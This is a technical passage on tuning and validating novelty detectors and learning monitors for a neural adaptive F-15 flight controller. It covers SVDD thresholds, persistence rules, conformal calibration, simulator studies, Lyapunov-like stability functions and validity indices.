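The parameter ν limits the share of training points outside the boundary. Raising ν pulls the boundary inwards, so false alarms increase, misses decrease, and a growing failure crosses the boundary sooner.

Kakde and colleagues define this parameter as the expected fraction of outliers, which suggests that engineers can set it by estimating what share of the training frames is corrupt. That share is close to zero for simulator data without sensor faults, but recorded flights may need a higher value.

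As with the 800 F-15 frames, ν doesn't give the false-alarm rate in flight. With s = 0.25, both training points in the example lie on the boundary rather than outside it, so the fit satisfies the bound for any ν, yet the detector rejects nearly every new point. This problem can only be found by testing the detector on data that wasn't used in the fit.

### The threshold

Engineers can change the threshold without refitting the detector. Raising it reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more failures and takes longer to detect those that grow slowly. With s = 1, raising the threshold from 0.316 to 0.5 extends the accepted interval by about 0.21 on each side, which provides the margin that the smallest sphere lacks.

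The same threshold has a different effect at another kernel width. With s = 0.25, a threshold of 0.5 equals R² and excludes the midpoint. A threshold of 1.47 would admit everything from about −0.47 to 1.47, and a threshold of 1.5, the maximum score, would admit every point. A high threshold can compensate for a narrow kernel, but the range of usable thresholds is tiny, so it makes sense to choose the width first.

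One way to set the threshold, called the Neyman-Pearson approach, is to fix the false-alarm rate and then minimise misses. *Online Anomaly Detection in the Neyman-Pearson Hypothesis Testing Framework* (Can, 2022) illustrates this with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, one for normal data centred on 0 and one for anomalies centred on 2. A threshold of 1 minimises the total error but flags 16 percent of normal samples. Limiting false alarms to 5 percent requires a threshold of 1.65, which raises the miss rate from 16 to 36 percent. A one-class detector models only normal data, so engineers can fix its false-alarm rate but can't calculate its miss rate.

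### How long a departure must last

A monitor that runs at 20 Hz, the frame rate of the F-15 simulator data, makes 72,000 decisions an hour. If 1 percent of normal frames exceed the threshold, it raises about 720 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold until only one normal frame an hour exceeds it is rarely practical. In Can's example, the threshold would have to be 4.19, at which the detector would miss 98.6 percent of the anomalous samples.

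The usual way to reduce false alarms is a persistence rule, which raises an alarm only after several novel frames in a row. Requiring ten frames delays the alarm by half a second. Consecutive frames are not independent, because an aircraft at an unusual angle of attack in one frame is still at one a twentieth of a second later. The false alarm rate therefore can't be calculated by multiplying the per-frame probabilities. With a probability of 0.01 per frame, that calculation would give 10⁻²⁰ for ten frames, or roughly one false alarm in 10¹⁵ hours.

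In a simple model, the frame after a novel one is also novel with probability q, while the overall rate of novel frames stays at 1 percent. Novel frames then arrive in bursts that average 1/(1 − q) frames, and a burst reaches ten frames with probability q⁹.

| q | Bursts per hour | Bursts of at least ten frames per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent frames) | 713 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.5 | 360 | 0.7 |
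| 0.9 | 72 | 28 |
| 0.95 | 36 | 23 |
| 0.99 | 7.2 | 6.6 |

Every row has the same 720 novel frames an hour. With q = 0.9, the ten-frame rule still produces 28 false alarms an hour, and getting below one an hour would require a run of 42 frames, or 2.1 seconds. A pilot therefore can't tell from the per-frame rate alone how often the alarm will sound.

Requiring a longer run of novel frames also increases misses, because a single normal-looking frame resets the count. If a failure makes each frame novel with probability 0.8, independently of the others, a run of ten takes 42 frames on average, or about two seconds. If the probability is 0.5, it takes an average of 2,046 frames, or 102 seconds.

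A cumulative sum avoids the reset. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, use one in a monitor for self-driving cars:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Mₜ − δ), with an alarm when Sₜ > τ.

Mₜ measures how novel the current input is. The software subtracts an allowance, δ, at every step so that the sum doesn't creep upwards on normal data. A normal frame lowers the sum without resetting it to zero. Raising δ or τ reduces false alarms but delays detection.

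### Choosing the settings by trial or by rule

Liu and colleagues left the F-15 threshold to be set by trials within each kind of data. In trials, engineers can use everything they know about the aircraft, and they can measure misses as well as false alarms if they have simulated failures. However, the resulting threshold holds only for the failures and flight conditions tested, and engineers must repeat the trials if the aircraft or its sensors change. Hussein and Anwar describe versions of SVDD that automate the search with optimisers modelled on grasshoppers and sparrows, but these optimisers still need some measure for comparing settings.

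Several rules set the kernel width from the training data alone. In one, the peak criterion, Kakde and colleagues fit the detector at many widths and record the optimal value of the dual objective, V(s), at each. V falls as the kernel widens, and they choose the first width at which its second derivative is zero, which is where V falls fastest. For the strict sphere, V equals R². In the two-point example, V = (1 − e^(−1/s²))/2, and the criterion gives s = √(2/3), or about 0.82, which is wide enough for the detector to accept the midpoint.

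The search is slow. *A new bandwidth selection criterion for using SVDD to analyze hyperspectral data* (2018) puts it at a couple of hundred fits for a smooth curve, and *Kernel Bandwidth Selection for SVDD* (2016) proposes a sampling version for large data sets. Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues (2017), in *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection*, replace the search with a formula. Converted to the kernel exp(−|x − y|²/s²), it is

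s = √(2D² / ln((N − 1)/δ²)).

D² is the mean squared distance between pairs of training points, N is the number of points, and δ (unrelated to the allowance above) is a tolerance that the paper sets to √2 × 10⁻⁶. The formula guarantees that the kernel is wide enough for at least some training points to look related. For 800 frames of seven variables, each scaled to a variance of 1, it gives s ≈ 0.91. For the two-point example it gives 0.27, at which the detector rejects the midpoint. Two points are an unfair test of a rule for large data sets, but this value differs threefold from the peak criterion's, which is a reason to check any automatic choice.

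The published comparisons use data from outside flight control. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the formula did about as well as the peak criterion on two-dimensional shapes without separate clusters. On one data set with four clusters, the formula merged two that lay close together, while the peak criterion kept them separate. On an aircraft, a detector that merged clusters this way could treat states between two normal flight conditions as normal.

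Kakde and colleagues also tested the peak criterion on a simulated chemical plant with 41 variables and 20 kinds of fault. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The width chosen by the peak criterion scored 0.229, close to the 0.238 of the best width they tried, but both widths gave poor detectors.

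### Artificial outliers and held-out flights

Engineers lack failure data, so they use artificial outliers instead. Software draws random points from a box around the normal data and counts how many the detector accepts. Engineers prefer settings at which the detector accepts few of these points but still accepts normal flight. Liu and colleagues remark that random draws from outside the normal class are the only well-defined outliers available to a one-class classifier.

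Kakde and colleagues checked their rule in a similar way. They sampled 600 points from inside a random polygon, laid a grid of 40,000 points over it, and labelled each grid point as inside or outside. They used the labels to find the width with the highest F1 score. The width chosen by the peak criterion scored more than 90 percent of that maximum for polygons of every complexity they tried.

Testing with artificial outliers works less well as the number of variables grows. A circle fills 79 percent of the square around it, but a seven-dimensional ball fills only 3.7 percent of its box. With F-15 frames, most artificial outliers would therefore land in the corners, far from normal flight, where nearly any setting would reject them. A jammed stabilator also wouldn't produce random combinations of Mach number, altitude and derivative errors. Artificial outliers can show that a boundary is far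 too loose, but they don't measure how many real failures the detector would miss.

Engineers fit the detector to some normal flights, measure its false-alarm rate directly on others, and adjust the threshold until that rate is tolerable. They need to hold out whole flights. If they hold out random frames instead, almost every held-out frame has a near-identical neighbour in the training set, recorded a twentieth of a second earlier or later, and the measured false-alarm rate comes out too low.

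If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate, T hours without one show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most about 3/T per hour. Showing that the detector gives fewer than one false alarm in 100 hours therefore takes about 300 hours without a false alarm.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses held-out normal data in a way that guarantees a false-alarm rate, under one assumption. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, set out the standard version. Engineers fit the detector to one part of the normal data and compute scores S₁ to Sₙ on the rest, the calibration set. A new frame with score S then receives a p-value:

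p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ S) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate the engineers chose. If three of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as S, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. The added ones count the new frame itself and keep p above zero.

For a normal frame, the probability that p ≤ α is at most α. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration points and the new point would not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is the highest with probability 1/(n + 1) and among the top two with probability 2/(n + 1). This holds for any kernel width, so even a badly fitted detector keeps its false-alarm guarantee, but its calibrated threshold may be so high that it misses most failures.

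The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a per-frame rate of 1 in 72,000 requires at least 71,999 calibration scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues also point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that the guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, whereas an engineer has only one. With 99 independent scores and α = 0.01, the threshold is the highest calibration score. The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 2 percent is then 0.98⁹⁹, or about 13.5 percent, so roughly one team in seven would get more than twice the false-alarm rate it planned for. The paper offers stricter p-values that are valid for the particular calibration set in use, with a probability chosen in advance, but a detector that uses them finds fewer true anomalies.

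### When frames are correlated

Consecutive frames from one flight are not exchangeable, because altitude and angle of attack change gradually and the order of the frames therefore carries information. A new flight at 30,000 feet is also easy to distinguish from calibration data recorded at 20,000 feet. Scores within a flight tend to rise and fall together, so an average alarm rate of 1 percent per frame over many flights could mean 99 flights with no alarms and one with an alarm on every frame.

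Pooling the p-values of many frames can raise the false-alarm rate above its intended level. Bates and colleagues examined Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values and assumes that they are independent. Even when the data are independent, p-values computed from the same calibration set are slightly correlated. With three times as many new points as calibration points, a test designed for a 5 percent false-alarm rate actually has a rate of about 20.5 percent. A monitor with 800 calibration frames, running at 20 Hz, would reach that ratio after two minutes.

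Sequential methods accumulate evidence over time. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the conformal martingale, a running product M that starts at 1 and that the software multiplies by εp^(ε−1) at each frame. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p, which is 5 for p = 0.01 and less than 1 for any p above 0.25. Three frames with p = 0.01 raise M from 1 to 125, while an isolated small p-value has little lasting effect. If the p-values are valid given everything that came before, the probability that M ever reaches a level λ is at most 1/λ. An alarm level of 100 then limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole stream to 1 percent.

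Flight data would cause two problems for this method. First, eleven consecutive frames with p = 0.1 also take M from 1 to above 100, so a healthy aircraft that spent 0.55 seconds in the most unusual tenth of normal flight could set off the alarm. Second, M shrinks during normal operation. After one minute of ordinary p-values at 20 Hz, M would typically take about 147 frames with p = 0.01, or more than seven seconds, to reach 100. Hennhöfer and colleagues include a version that keeps restarting the product, which makes it more sensitive to late changes but doesn't remove the correlation between consecutive frames.

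Cai and Koutsoukos handle correlation by limiting how far back the monitor looks. One of their detectors combines Deep SVDD with a martingale over a short sliding window, whose length they choose from the autocorrelation of the scores. Within that window, the differences between frames should be mostly noise. They acknowledge that the p-values are still not guaranteed to be independent, so the 1/λ bound does not apply to their alarm threshold. In simulated emergency braking, with heavier rain as the novelty, they report very few false alarms and a delay under one second.

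Adaptive methods instead change the weight of each past score. In *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026) learn weights between 0 and 1 that favour past errors resembling the current ones. The false-alarm rate is then at most α plus a weighted penalty for how much the distribution of the sequence would change if the new score swapped places with an old one. The penalty is zero for exchangeable data, but may be too large for the bound to be useful when flight conditions change quickly.

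The lowest usable rate is 1/(W + 1), where W is the sum of the weights. If each weight is 0.99 times the next more recent one, W is at most 100 and the monitor can't work at a rate below about 1 percent per frame. Such weights also discount old data quickly. At 20 Hz, data from the damaged aircraft would carry 63 percent of the weight five seconds after a failure, and the alarm would fade for the same reason as one based on γ. An adaptive detector on an aircraft therefore needs a fixed detector alongside it.

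A simpler approach is to calibrate on whole flights. Each held-out flight gets one score, the highest level that the novelty score maintained for ten consecutive frames. If the threshold is set at the largest score from 99 such flights, the chance of any false alarm on the next flight is at most 1 percent, provided that flight is exchangeable with the others. This guarantee holds even when frames within a flight are correlated, and it already accounts for the persistence rule. However, each flight supplies only one calibration score, regardless of its length.

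### Rates per flight hour and the flight envelope

Engineers should report a false-alarm rate per flight hour for each operating point, meaning each combination of the four settings. A rate of 1 percent per frame could mean seven alarms an hour or several hundred, depending on the frame rate, the correlation and the persistence rule. An hourly rate accounts for all three and lets engineers compare detectors that run at different speeds. They should also report the typical delay and the misses on specified failures, since a detector that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero.

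Satellite navigation already sets its false-alert rate from a limit on lost service. *ARAIM TSG Reference ADD v3.1* describes an algorithm that an aircraft's receiver uses to check its own position. The algorithm starts from an international limit of 8 × 10⁻⁶ on the probability of losing the service in any 15 seconds, and assigns part of that probability to false alerts. A 20 Hz monitor makes 300 decisions in 15 seconds. If it had to meet the same limit and its frames were independent, its false-alarm rate could be at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per frame, even with the whole limit assigned to false alarms.

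To convert an hourly requirement into a per-frame one, engineers need to know how many independent decisions an hour contains. *Integrity Risk Under Temporal Correlation for Horizontal ARAIM* estimates this number by simulating an hour of correlated errors many times and comparing the risk over the hour with the risk at a single moment. A case study in *ARAIM Temporal Correlation Effect on PHMI* found more than 1,700 effective samples. If an hour of F-15 frames were equivalent to 1,700 independent ones, a target of one false alarm in 100 hours would allow a false-alarm rate of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ per frame. Treating all 72,000 frames as independent would lower the allowed rate to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, which would require a much higher threshold and cause more misses.

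Nobody has such a figure for the F-15 detector, and calculating one is hard. In *Probability Bounds for False Alarm Analysis of Fault Detection Systems*, Hu and Seiler call time correlation the main difficulty in false-alarm analysis. They derive bounds on the false-alarm probability over a time window for signals that follow a stationary Gaussian process. In a separate paper, they used flight-test data to check the predicted false-alarm probability of a fault detector on an unmanned aircraft, and found that limited data was a central issue for certification.

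The hourly rate of false alarms also depends on which part of the flight envelope the aircraft flies in. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which an aircraft may fly, and the normal data must cover all of it. A detector with an average false-alarm rate of 1 percent on the calibration data could still raise an alarm on every frame in a region that supplies only 1 percent of those data. The alarm would then be continuous for as long as the aircraft stayed in that region.

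When calibration data covers flight conditions unevenly, engineers can give more weight to calibration frames from the conditions that the new flight visits most. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that reweighting can't correct for regions with no calibration data. For example, if no normal flight went above Mach 1, reweighting can't reveal what a healthy aircraft's scores look like above that speed.

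The F-15 fit used 40 seconds of simulated flight, and covering the whole flight envelope takes far more. Dividing the envelope into ten bands of Mach number, ten of altitude and five of angle of attack gives 500 combinations. Flying 40 seconds in each would take 5.6 hours, without varying fuel load, turbulence or manoeuvre. A single threshold for all 500 would be too strict in some and too loose in others. Setting a separate conformal threshold for each combination at the 1 percent level would require at least 99 calibration scores per combination, or 49,500 in total. Scores from the same few seconds of flight would provide little independent evidence.

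## Simulator experiments with the F-15 novelty detector

The West Virginia University group tested its novelty detector on simulated F-15 flights and published the work between 2003 and 2007. *Adaptive control software* (Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, 2004) describes the detector paired with monitors of the network's learning, and *Novelty detection for a neural network-based online adaptive system* (Liu, Cukic and Fuller, 2005) focuses on the detector. In the basic experiment, published in an October 2004 workshop paper, Liu and colleagues fitted SVDD to data from normal flight and then checked whether its scores rose when the simulated aircraft was damaged.

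### The 2004 study

The researchers had built their own F-15 simulator around NASA's first adaptive design. They fitted the detector to the 800 frames of one normal 40-second flight, then scored two test runs, each lasting 200 frames, or about 10 seconds. The damage began halfway through each run, at frame 100. In the first run, the left stabilator locked at +3 degrees, and in the second, the right aileron lost half its surface.

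Liu and colleagues count four sensor readings in each seven-number frame but name only Mach number, angle of attack and altitude. The frame's other three numbers are the derivative errors that one of the five DCS networks learns from. The study reports no results for the other four networks.

In both runs, the highest novelty scores came after frame 100. The broken aileron produced higher scores than the locked stabilator, and the aileron frames lay further outside the boundary. Liu and colleagues write that a large portion of the aileron data fell outside the boundary.

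That phrase doesn't give a detection rate, because the first half of the run is normal flight, and any of those frames in the plot should lie inside the boundary. The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. The researchers call them "probability-like" and base them on distance from the boundary, but they give no formula, so a score of 0.9 wouldn't mean a 90 percent chance of failure.

### Why the broken aileron scored higher

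Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to severity, arguing that losing part of a surface does more damage than a jam. This is plausible, but one jam and one loss aren't enough to tell whether the difference came from the kind of failure or its size. If the aircraft normally flew with its stabilators near +3 degrees, locking one there would change little at first. A stabilator locked at a much larger angle might have scored higher than the broken aileron.

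The ranking may also depend on which network's data the detector examines. A broken aileron mainly weakens roll control, while a jammed stabilator mainly disturbs pitch. Three derivative errors from one network show only part of either change, so a detector on another network's data could rank the two failures differently. The score measures distance from normal data, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous failure.

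The two failures scored differently, so they can't both have reached the Gaussian kernel's ceiling. At least the stabilator frames must have stayed below it. The size of the score distinguished these two failures, which matters for any filter that relies on the degree of novelty.

The runs also ended five seconds after the failure, which may be too soon to show its full effect. NASA's version of the controller identifies parameters from the last 10 seconds of flight. If the simulator did the same, half of that data still came from the intact aircraft at the end of each run, and the derivative errors and the scores might have kept growing in a longer run. Liu and colleagues don't report how long the detector took to respond to either failure.

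### What two test runs can establish

Liu and colleagues conclude that their techniques separated faulty behaviour from normal events in real time. Their evidence is a set of plots, and they report no false-alarm or miss rates. The size of the test would have limited what those rates could show.

The two runs together contain 200 normal frames, or 10 seconds of normal flight. Even if none of those frames set off an alarm, the 3/T rule would give only 95 percent confidence that the false alarm rate is below about 1,080 an hour.

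The evidence on misses is just as weak. The detector caught both failures, but one that misses 78 percent of failures would still have a 5 percent chance of doing that, so the result can't rule out a miss rate that high with 95 percent confidence. Showing a miss rate below 5 percent with the same confidence would have required the detector to catch 59 out of 59 failures, drawn at random from the kinds it is supposed to catch.

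The number of support vectors could have provided a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. The paper describes the strict sphere, which encloses every training frame. Removing one frame and refitting leaves this sphere unchanged unless the frame is a support vector, so only support vectors can fall outside. If 40 of the 800 frames were support vectors, at most 5 percent of frames would count as novel when removed one at a time. If the frames were independent, the share of support vectors would also limit the average false-alarm rate on new data. Neighbouring frames from one flight aren't independent, so the true rate could be higher, but the estimate would still have been useful. Liu and colleagues don't give the number of support vectors, the kernel width or the threshold, so nobody can reconstruct their boundary from the paper.

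A bigger gap is the lack of a healthy test flight. When a stabilator jams, the nose pitches up or down, and angle of attack, speed and altitude all start to change. The novelty score could rise because of these sensor readings alone, even if the derivative errors stayed small. A healthy aircraft that began to climb could produce a similar rise. Two further tests would have helped to separate these causes:

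- score a healthy flight whose manoeuvres differ from those in the training data;
- refit the detector to the derivative errors alone and score the same two failures again.

The results show that damaged flight left the region covered by one 40-second normal flight, but not how often other normal flights would leave it too.

Liu and colleagues mention the high noise level of real flight conditions. The strict sphere leaves no margin, so if the simulated readings were cleaner than real ones, ordinary sensor noise could push healthy frames over the boundary. A complete monitor would also need to cover all five DCS networks, and five separate detectors could together raise up to five times as many false alarms as one.

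*Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks* (Yerramalla, 2005), from the same group, presents ROC curves for a different set of tools, monitors that track the network's learning. An ROC curve plots the share of real events detected against the share of false alarms as the threshold changes. The group could also have drawn one for the novelty detector from the 2004 runs, since each frame has a score and comes either before or after a known failure. The curve would have covered only two failures, but it would have shown how much the scores from before and after a failure overlapped.

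### Separating transients from failures

The 2004 study didn't test transients. The group addressed them in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, which describes a filter that sorts disturbances by how novel they are and how long the novelty lasts.

The group describes transients as disturbances that do not persist or may not affect performance, and failures as events that persist or have a major impact. Because of the "or" in each description, some events fit both. A violent gust is brief but can have a major impact. A small, constant sensor error persists but may hardly affect performance. Combining degree and duration gives four cases, two of them ambiguous:

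| | Slightly novel | Highly novel |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Probably a transient | A gust, a corrupt reading or the start of a failure |
| Lasting | A minor failure, or healthy flight outside the normal data | Probably a failure |

Suppose the filter declares a failure as soon as a score exceeds a high limit, but requires ten frames in a row for lower scores. If the altimeter then reads zero for a single frame at 20,000 feet, the score could jump close to its maximum. The filter would declare a failure and pass the network the corrupt frame it is meant to block. Requiring three highly novel frames would stop a single bad reading but add a delay of 0.15 seconds, and a longer gust would still get through.

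Relying on duration can also cause false alarms. When a healthy aircraft enters a part of the flight envelope missing from the training data, the filter's confidence that the aircraft has failed increases the longer the aircraft stays there.

The filter must also either discard or store the frames that arrive while it waits. With a ten-frame delay, discarding them would deprive the network of 10 of the 100 damaged frames in each of the 2004 runs. Storing them and releasing them after the decision would avoid that loss, but the network would still start learning half a second late. The group argues for monitoring on several time scales, combining immediate analysis of incoming data with buffered indicators of lasting failure. This would suit Type II learning, in which the network trains from a buffer, because the filter could remove transients before training begins. Type I learning trains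 on every frame as it arrives, which leaves no time to remove them first.

According to its abstract, the study of the F-15 system showed that the detector "effectively filters out transients and detects failures". The abstract gives no figures for this. To judge the filter, readers would need at least the share of transients it stopped, the share of failures it let through, and the delay before it let them through. The runs would also need to include failures that begin during a transient, such as a wing breaking in turbulence. In that case the frames are already novel when the failure occurs, and the filter has to detect that the cause has changed.

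### The "decompose and combine" method

The detector also needed to be fast enough to use. According to Liu, the number of computing steps in standard SVDD grows as O(n³), where n is the number of data points and constant factors are ignored. Sun, Qu and colleagues (2013) give the same figure in *Heuristic sample reduction method for support vector data description* and add that memory grows as O(n²), since a full kernel matrix has an entry for every pair of points. Liu's dissertation reduces the number of steps to O(n^(3/2) log n) with a strategy called "decompose and combine".

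The table shows what this means for different amounts of flight data, with base-2 logarithms and constant factors set to 1. The last row corresponds to 40 seconds in each of the 500 combinations of flight conditions from the earlier example.

| Training frames | n³ | n^(3/2) log n | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5.1 × 10⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁵ | about 2,300 |
| 1,600 | 4.1 × 10⁹ | 6.8 × 10⁵ | about 6,000 |
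| 400,000 | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁹ | about 14 million |

On a computer that performs a billion of these steps a second, the standard fit to 800 frames would take about half a second and the faster one about 0.2 milliseconds. For 400,000 frames, the standard fit would take about two years and the faster one about five seconds. Constant factors could change these times a good deal, but not how quickly the gap grows.

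Splitting the data reduces the computation because the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of frames. Fitting one sphere to all 800 frames takes 800³, or 512 million, steps. A simple generic scheme divides the frames into eight groups of 100 and fits a sphere to each, which takes 8 × 100³, or 8 million, steps. It then fits a final sphere to only the support vectors from those groups. If each group has ten, the final fit covers 80 points and adds 512,000 steps, bringing the total to about a sixtieth of the steps for a single fit. Liu's much larger reduction must come from a more elaborate scheme than this single split.

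Splitting can also change the result. In a two-dimensional example, one group contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 4), and another contains only (5, −20). The smallest circle around the first group has its centre at (5, 0) and a radius of 5. The simple version discards (5, 4) because it lies inside this circle. The smallest circle around the three remaining points has its centre at about (5, −9.4) and a radius of about 10.6. The discarded point is 13.4 from this centre, so the detector would classify a normal training point as novel. The correct circle around all four points has a radius of 12. Software can repair this error by checking every discarded point against the final sphere, adding back any that lie outside and fitting again, but the extra rounds reduce the saving.

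Other researchers accepted a small loss of accuracy in exchange for speed. In *ν-Anomica*, Das, Bhaduri and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center trained a version of the one-class support vector machine on fewer points, aiming to approximate the exact boundary closely.

Liu says the reduction makes the detector feasible in real time, but scoring new frames already took little computation. A detector with 50 support vectors needs only 1,000 kernel evaluations a second at 20 Hz. A faster fit matters during flight if the software refits the detector as new data arrive, because a half-second fit would take as long as ten frames. But refitting in flight could lead the detector to accept damage as normal, just as γ fades once the controller has stored points from the damaged aircraft.

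The faster fit is more useful on the ground, where engineers could fit the detector to hundreds of normal flights. That would address the main weakness of the 2004 study, which relied on a single 40-second run. Engineers would still need data from those flights, and from separate flights to measure false alarms.

### Whether the detector flew

The results in the 2004 paper come from a simulator, and the group also generated the test data for *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* in a flight simulator. NASA flew the first adaptive design, but the safety monitor that Williams describes on that aircraft used fixed limits, not SVDD. Running the detector on recordings from the 2003 flights could have tested it on real sensor data without putting it on board.

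No known publication describes such a test or a flight with the detector running, although either may have taken place.

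## Simulator experiments that monitor the learning network itself

A novelty detector on the incoming data gives the same alarm for a jammed stabilator whether the network then learns the right correction, a wrong one or none. Checking the learning therefore requires examining the network itself. Researchers tried three ways of doing this in F-15 simulators. Two apply to the DCS. One uses functions that track whether its learning is settling down, and the other computes a validity index for each of its outputs. The third method puts a Bayesian interval around the output of the Sigma-Pi network.

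### Lyapunov stability

The tracking functions borrow from a method by the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov for showing that a system settles without solving its equations. Let e be the gap between the system's present state and the solution it should settle at. A Lyapunov function V turns e into a single number and meets three conditions in a region around the solution:

- V(0) = 0;
- V(e) > 0 for every other e;
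- V does not increase from one step to the next, wherever in the region the system is.

A system with such a function is stable in Lyapunov's sense, meaning that it stays close to the solution if it starts close. If V always decreases, the system also approaches the solution, which is asymptotic stability. If it does so from every starting point, the stability is global. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, describe the method as an analysis of energy, in which a system is stable if its total energy stays constant or falls.

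A single DCS node shows how such a proof works. Suppose the same training point x arrives at every cycle. The Kohonen rule moves the node w by ε(x − w), so the gap e = x − w shrinks to (1 − ε)e. With V = e² and ε = 0.1, each cycle multiplies V by 0.81. V therefore falls toward zero from any starting point, which proves global asymptotic stability.

The proof requires x to stay fixed. If x moves by a distance d every cycle, the gap settles at d/ε, or ten times d, and V never reaches zero even though the node is following the data correctly. Yerramalla therefore used proofs for networks that learn from fixed data and developed monitors for data that change over time.

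### Four functions for the DCS

A real DCS has many nodes and several inputs and outputs, so checking each dimension separately would mean watching several dozen graphs. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues reduced these graphs to four functions, which they call Lyapunov-like. The functions compare distances within the network with distances in the training data, so a low value means the network's shape matches the data. The functions cover both learning rules, Kohonen's for moving nodes and Hebb's for connecting them.

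The paper leaves out the formulas. For Kohonen's rule, a natural measure would be the average distance from a training point to its nearest node. For Hebb's rule, it could be the distance from that point to the nodes connected to the nearest one. Liu and colleagues kept four functions because each responded more strongly to some failures than to others.

Liu and colleagues tested the functions on the two simulated failures they had used for the novelty detector. The functions spiked at frame 100, when the failure began, and none had spiked markedly before then. With the locked stabilator, they approached zero again within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds. With the broken aileron they took longer, as the researchers expected for more severe damage. The researchers interpret the return towards zero as a sign that the network had adapted.

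The runs support only the conclusion that the network had caught up with its training data, which may still have been changing. If the simulator used NASA's 10-second identification window, only a quarter of the data in that window came from the damaged aircraft after 50 frames. The functions also can't reveal errors in the training data, because they use those data as the reference.

A spike also doesn't necessarily mean damage. In the one-node example, V jumps whenever x jumps, whether because of a broken aileron, a corrupt reading or a healthy aircraft entering a new flight condition. As with the novelty detector, a healthy flight with different manoeuvres would have shown how often spikes occur without damage.

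Four graphs are still a lot for a pilot to watch. Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Stability Monitoring and Analysis of Learning in Adaptive Systems*, merged several such functions into one degree of belief that learning is stable. They used Murphy's rule from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence from several sources. They report that the combined monitor detected diverging learning in data from an adaptive flight control system.

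Murphy's rule and Dempster's original rule treat disagreement between functions differently. Suppose three functions each assign 90 percent belief to "stable" and 10 percent to "unstable", while the fourth assigns 100 percent to "unstable". Dempster's rule multiplies the beliefs and rescales them, so the fourth function's zero makes the combined belief in "stable" zero despite the other three. Murphy's rule first averages the beliefs, which gives 67.5 percent for "stable", and then combines four copies of the average, which raises it to about 95 percent. This protects against one faulty monitor, but a failure that affects only one function could go unnoticed, even though the group had kept several functions because they react differently.

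### Why a falling function is not a proof

A proof of stability has to show that V does not increase at any state in the region. A simulator run shows only what happened at the states the network passed through, and the post-failure half of each run contains 100 frames. The functions rose at frame 100, so they break the third condition over the whole run. The failure changed the training data, and therefore the solution the network should settle at, so any proof would have to start again from that moment.

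The network can also settle on the wrong parameter values. Jacklin and colleagues describe a learner that adjusts one parameter by always moving downhill on an error curve with two valleys. If it starts on the wrong side, it stops at the bottom of the shallower valley. A function that measures how much the parameter is still changing would fall to zero there. A function that measures the remaining error would stay above zero, but engineers would need to know the lowest achievable error to recognise the problem.

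Jacklin and colleagues describe another case, in which good control stops the learning. The controller may perform well with only a rough model, and its commands then hardly vary. As in smooth flight, the learning algorithm receives little but sensor noise, and the estimated parameters drift towards zero. Engineers can switch learning off at intervals or add small test movements to the commands, but such fixes are hard to verify.

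Even a complete Lyapunov proof, like the theorems for kernel-based controllers, shows only that the error is bounded. Jacklin and colleagues note that it gives neither the size of the bound nor the time needed to reach it. The time matters because an aircraft may need useful learning within a few seconds. Yerramalla partly addressed the question of time with a method that predicts, from the size of a disturbance, how many learning cycles the network needs to become stable again. For the single node with ε = 0.1 running at 20 Hz, reducing a gap of 1 to 0.01 takes 44 cycles (2.2 seconds), and reducing a gap of 10 to 0.01 takes 66 cycles (3.3 seconds). A full DCS adds nodes and changes its connections while it learns, so its recovery is much harder to predict.

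Proofs and monitors can still complement each other. Liu and colleagues suggest that the software could save computing power by leaving the monitor off in flight conditions already known to be safe.

### The validity index

The tracking functions describe the whole network, but a controller uses one output at a time, and a network that has settled overall may still be unreliable at the current flight condition. Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting with Confidence*, therefore attach a validity index to each DCS output. The index is an estimated confidence interval, and a wide interval means low validity.

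The software collects the necessary statistics while the network learns. Some of this bookkeeping is already part of a DCS, which, as Tech Briefs notes, uses accumulated error to place new nodes. A simple interval needs only two statistics for each node, the number n of training points closest to it and the typical size s of the network's errors on them. The standard formula for the interval's half-width is

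half-width = t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

where t comes from Student's t distribution and is larger when n is small. The table applies this formula, as an illustration, to three nodes at 95 percent confidence.

| Training points near the node | Typical error s | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.082 |

The interval widens when there are few data, as at the second node, and when the network fits its data poorly, as at the third. Liu reports that in experiments with the F-15 system the index indicated both conditions effectively, and that it takes little computation. Her abstract doesn't give the share of bad outputs that the index caught.

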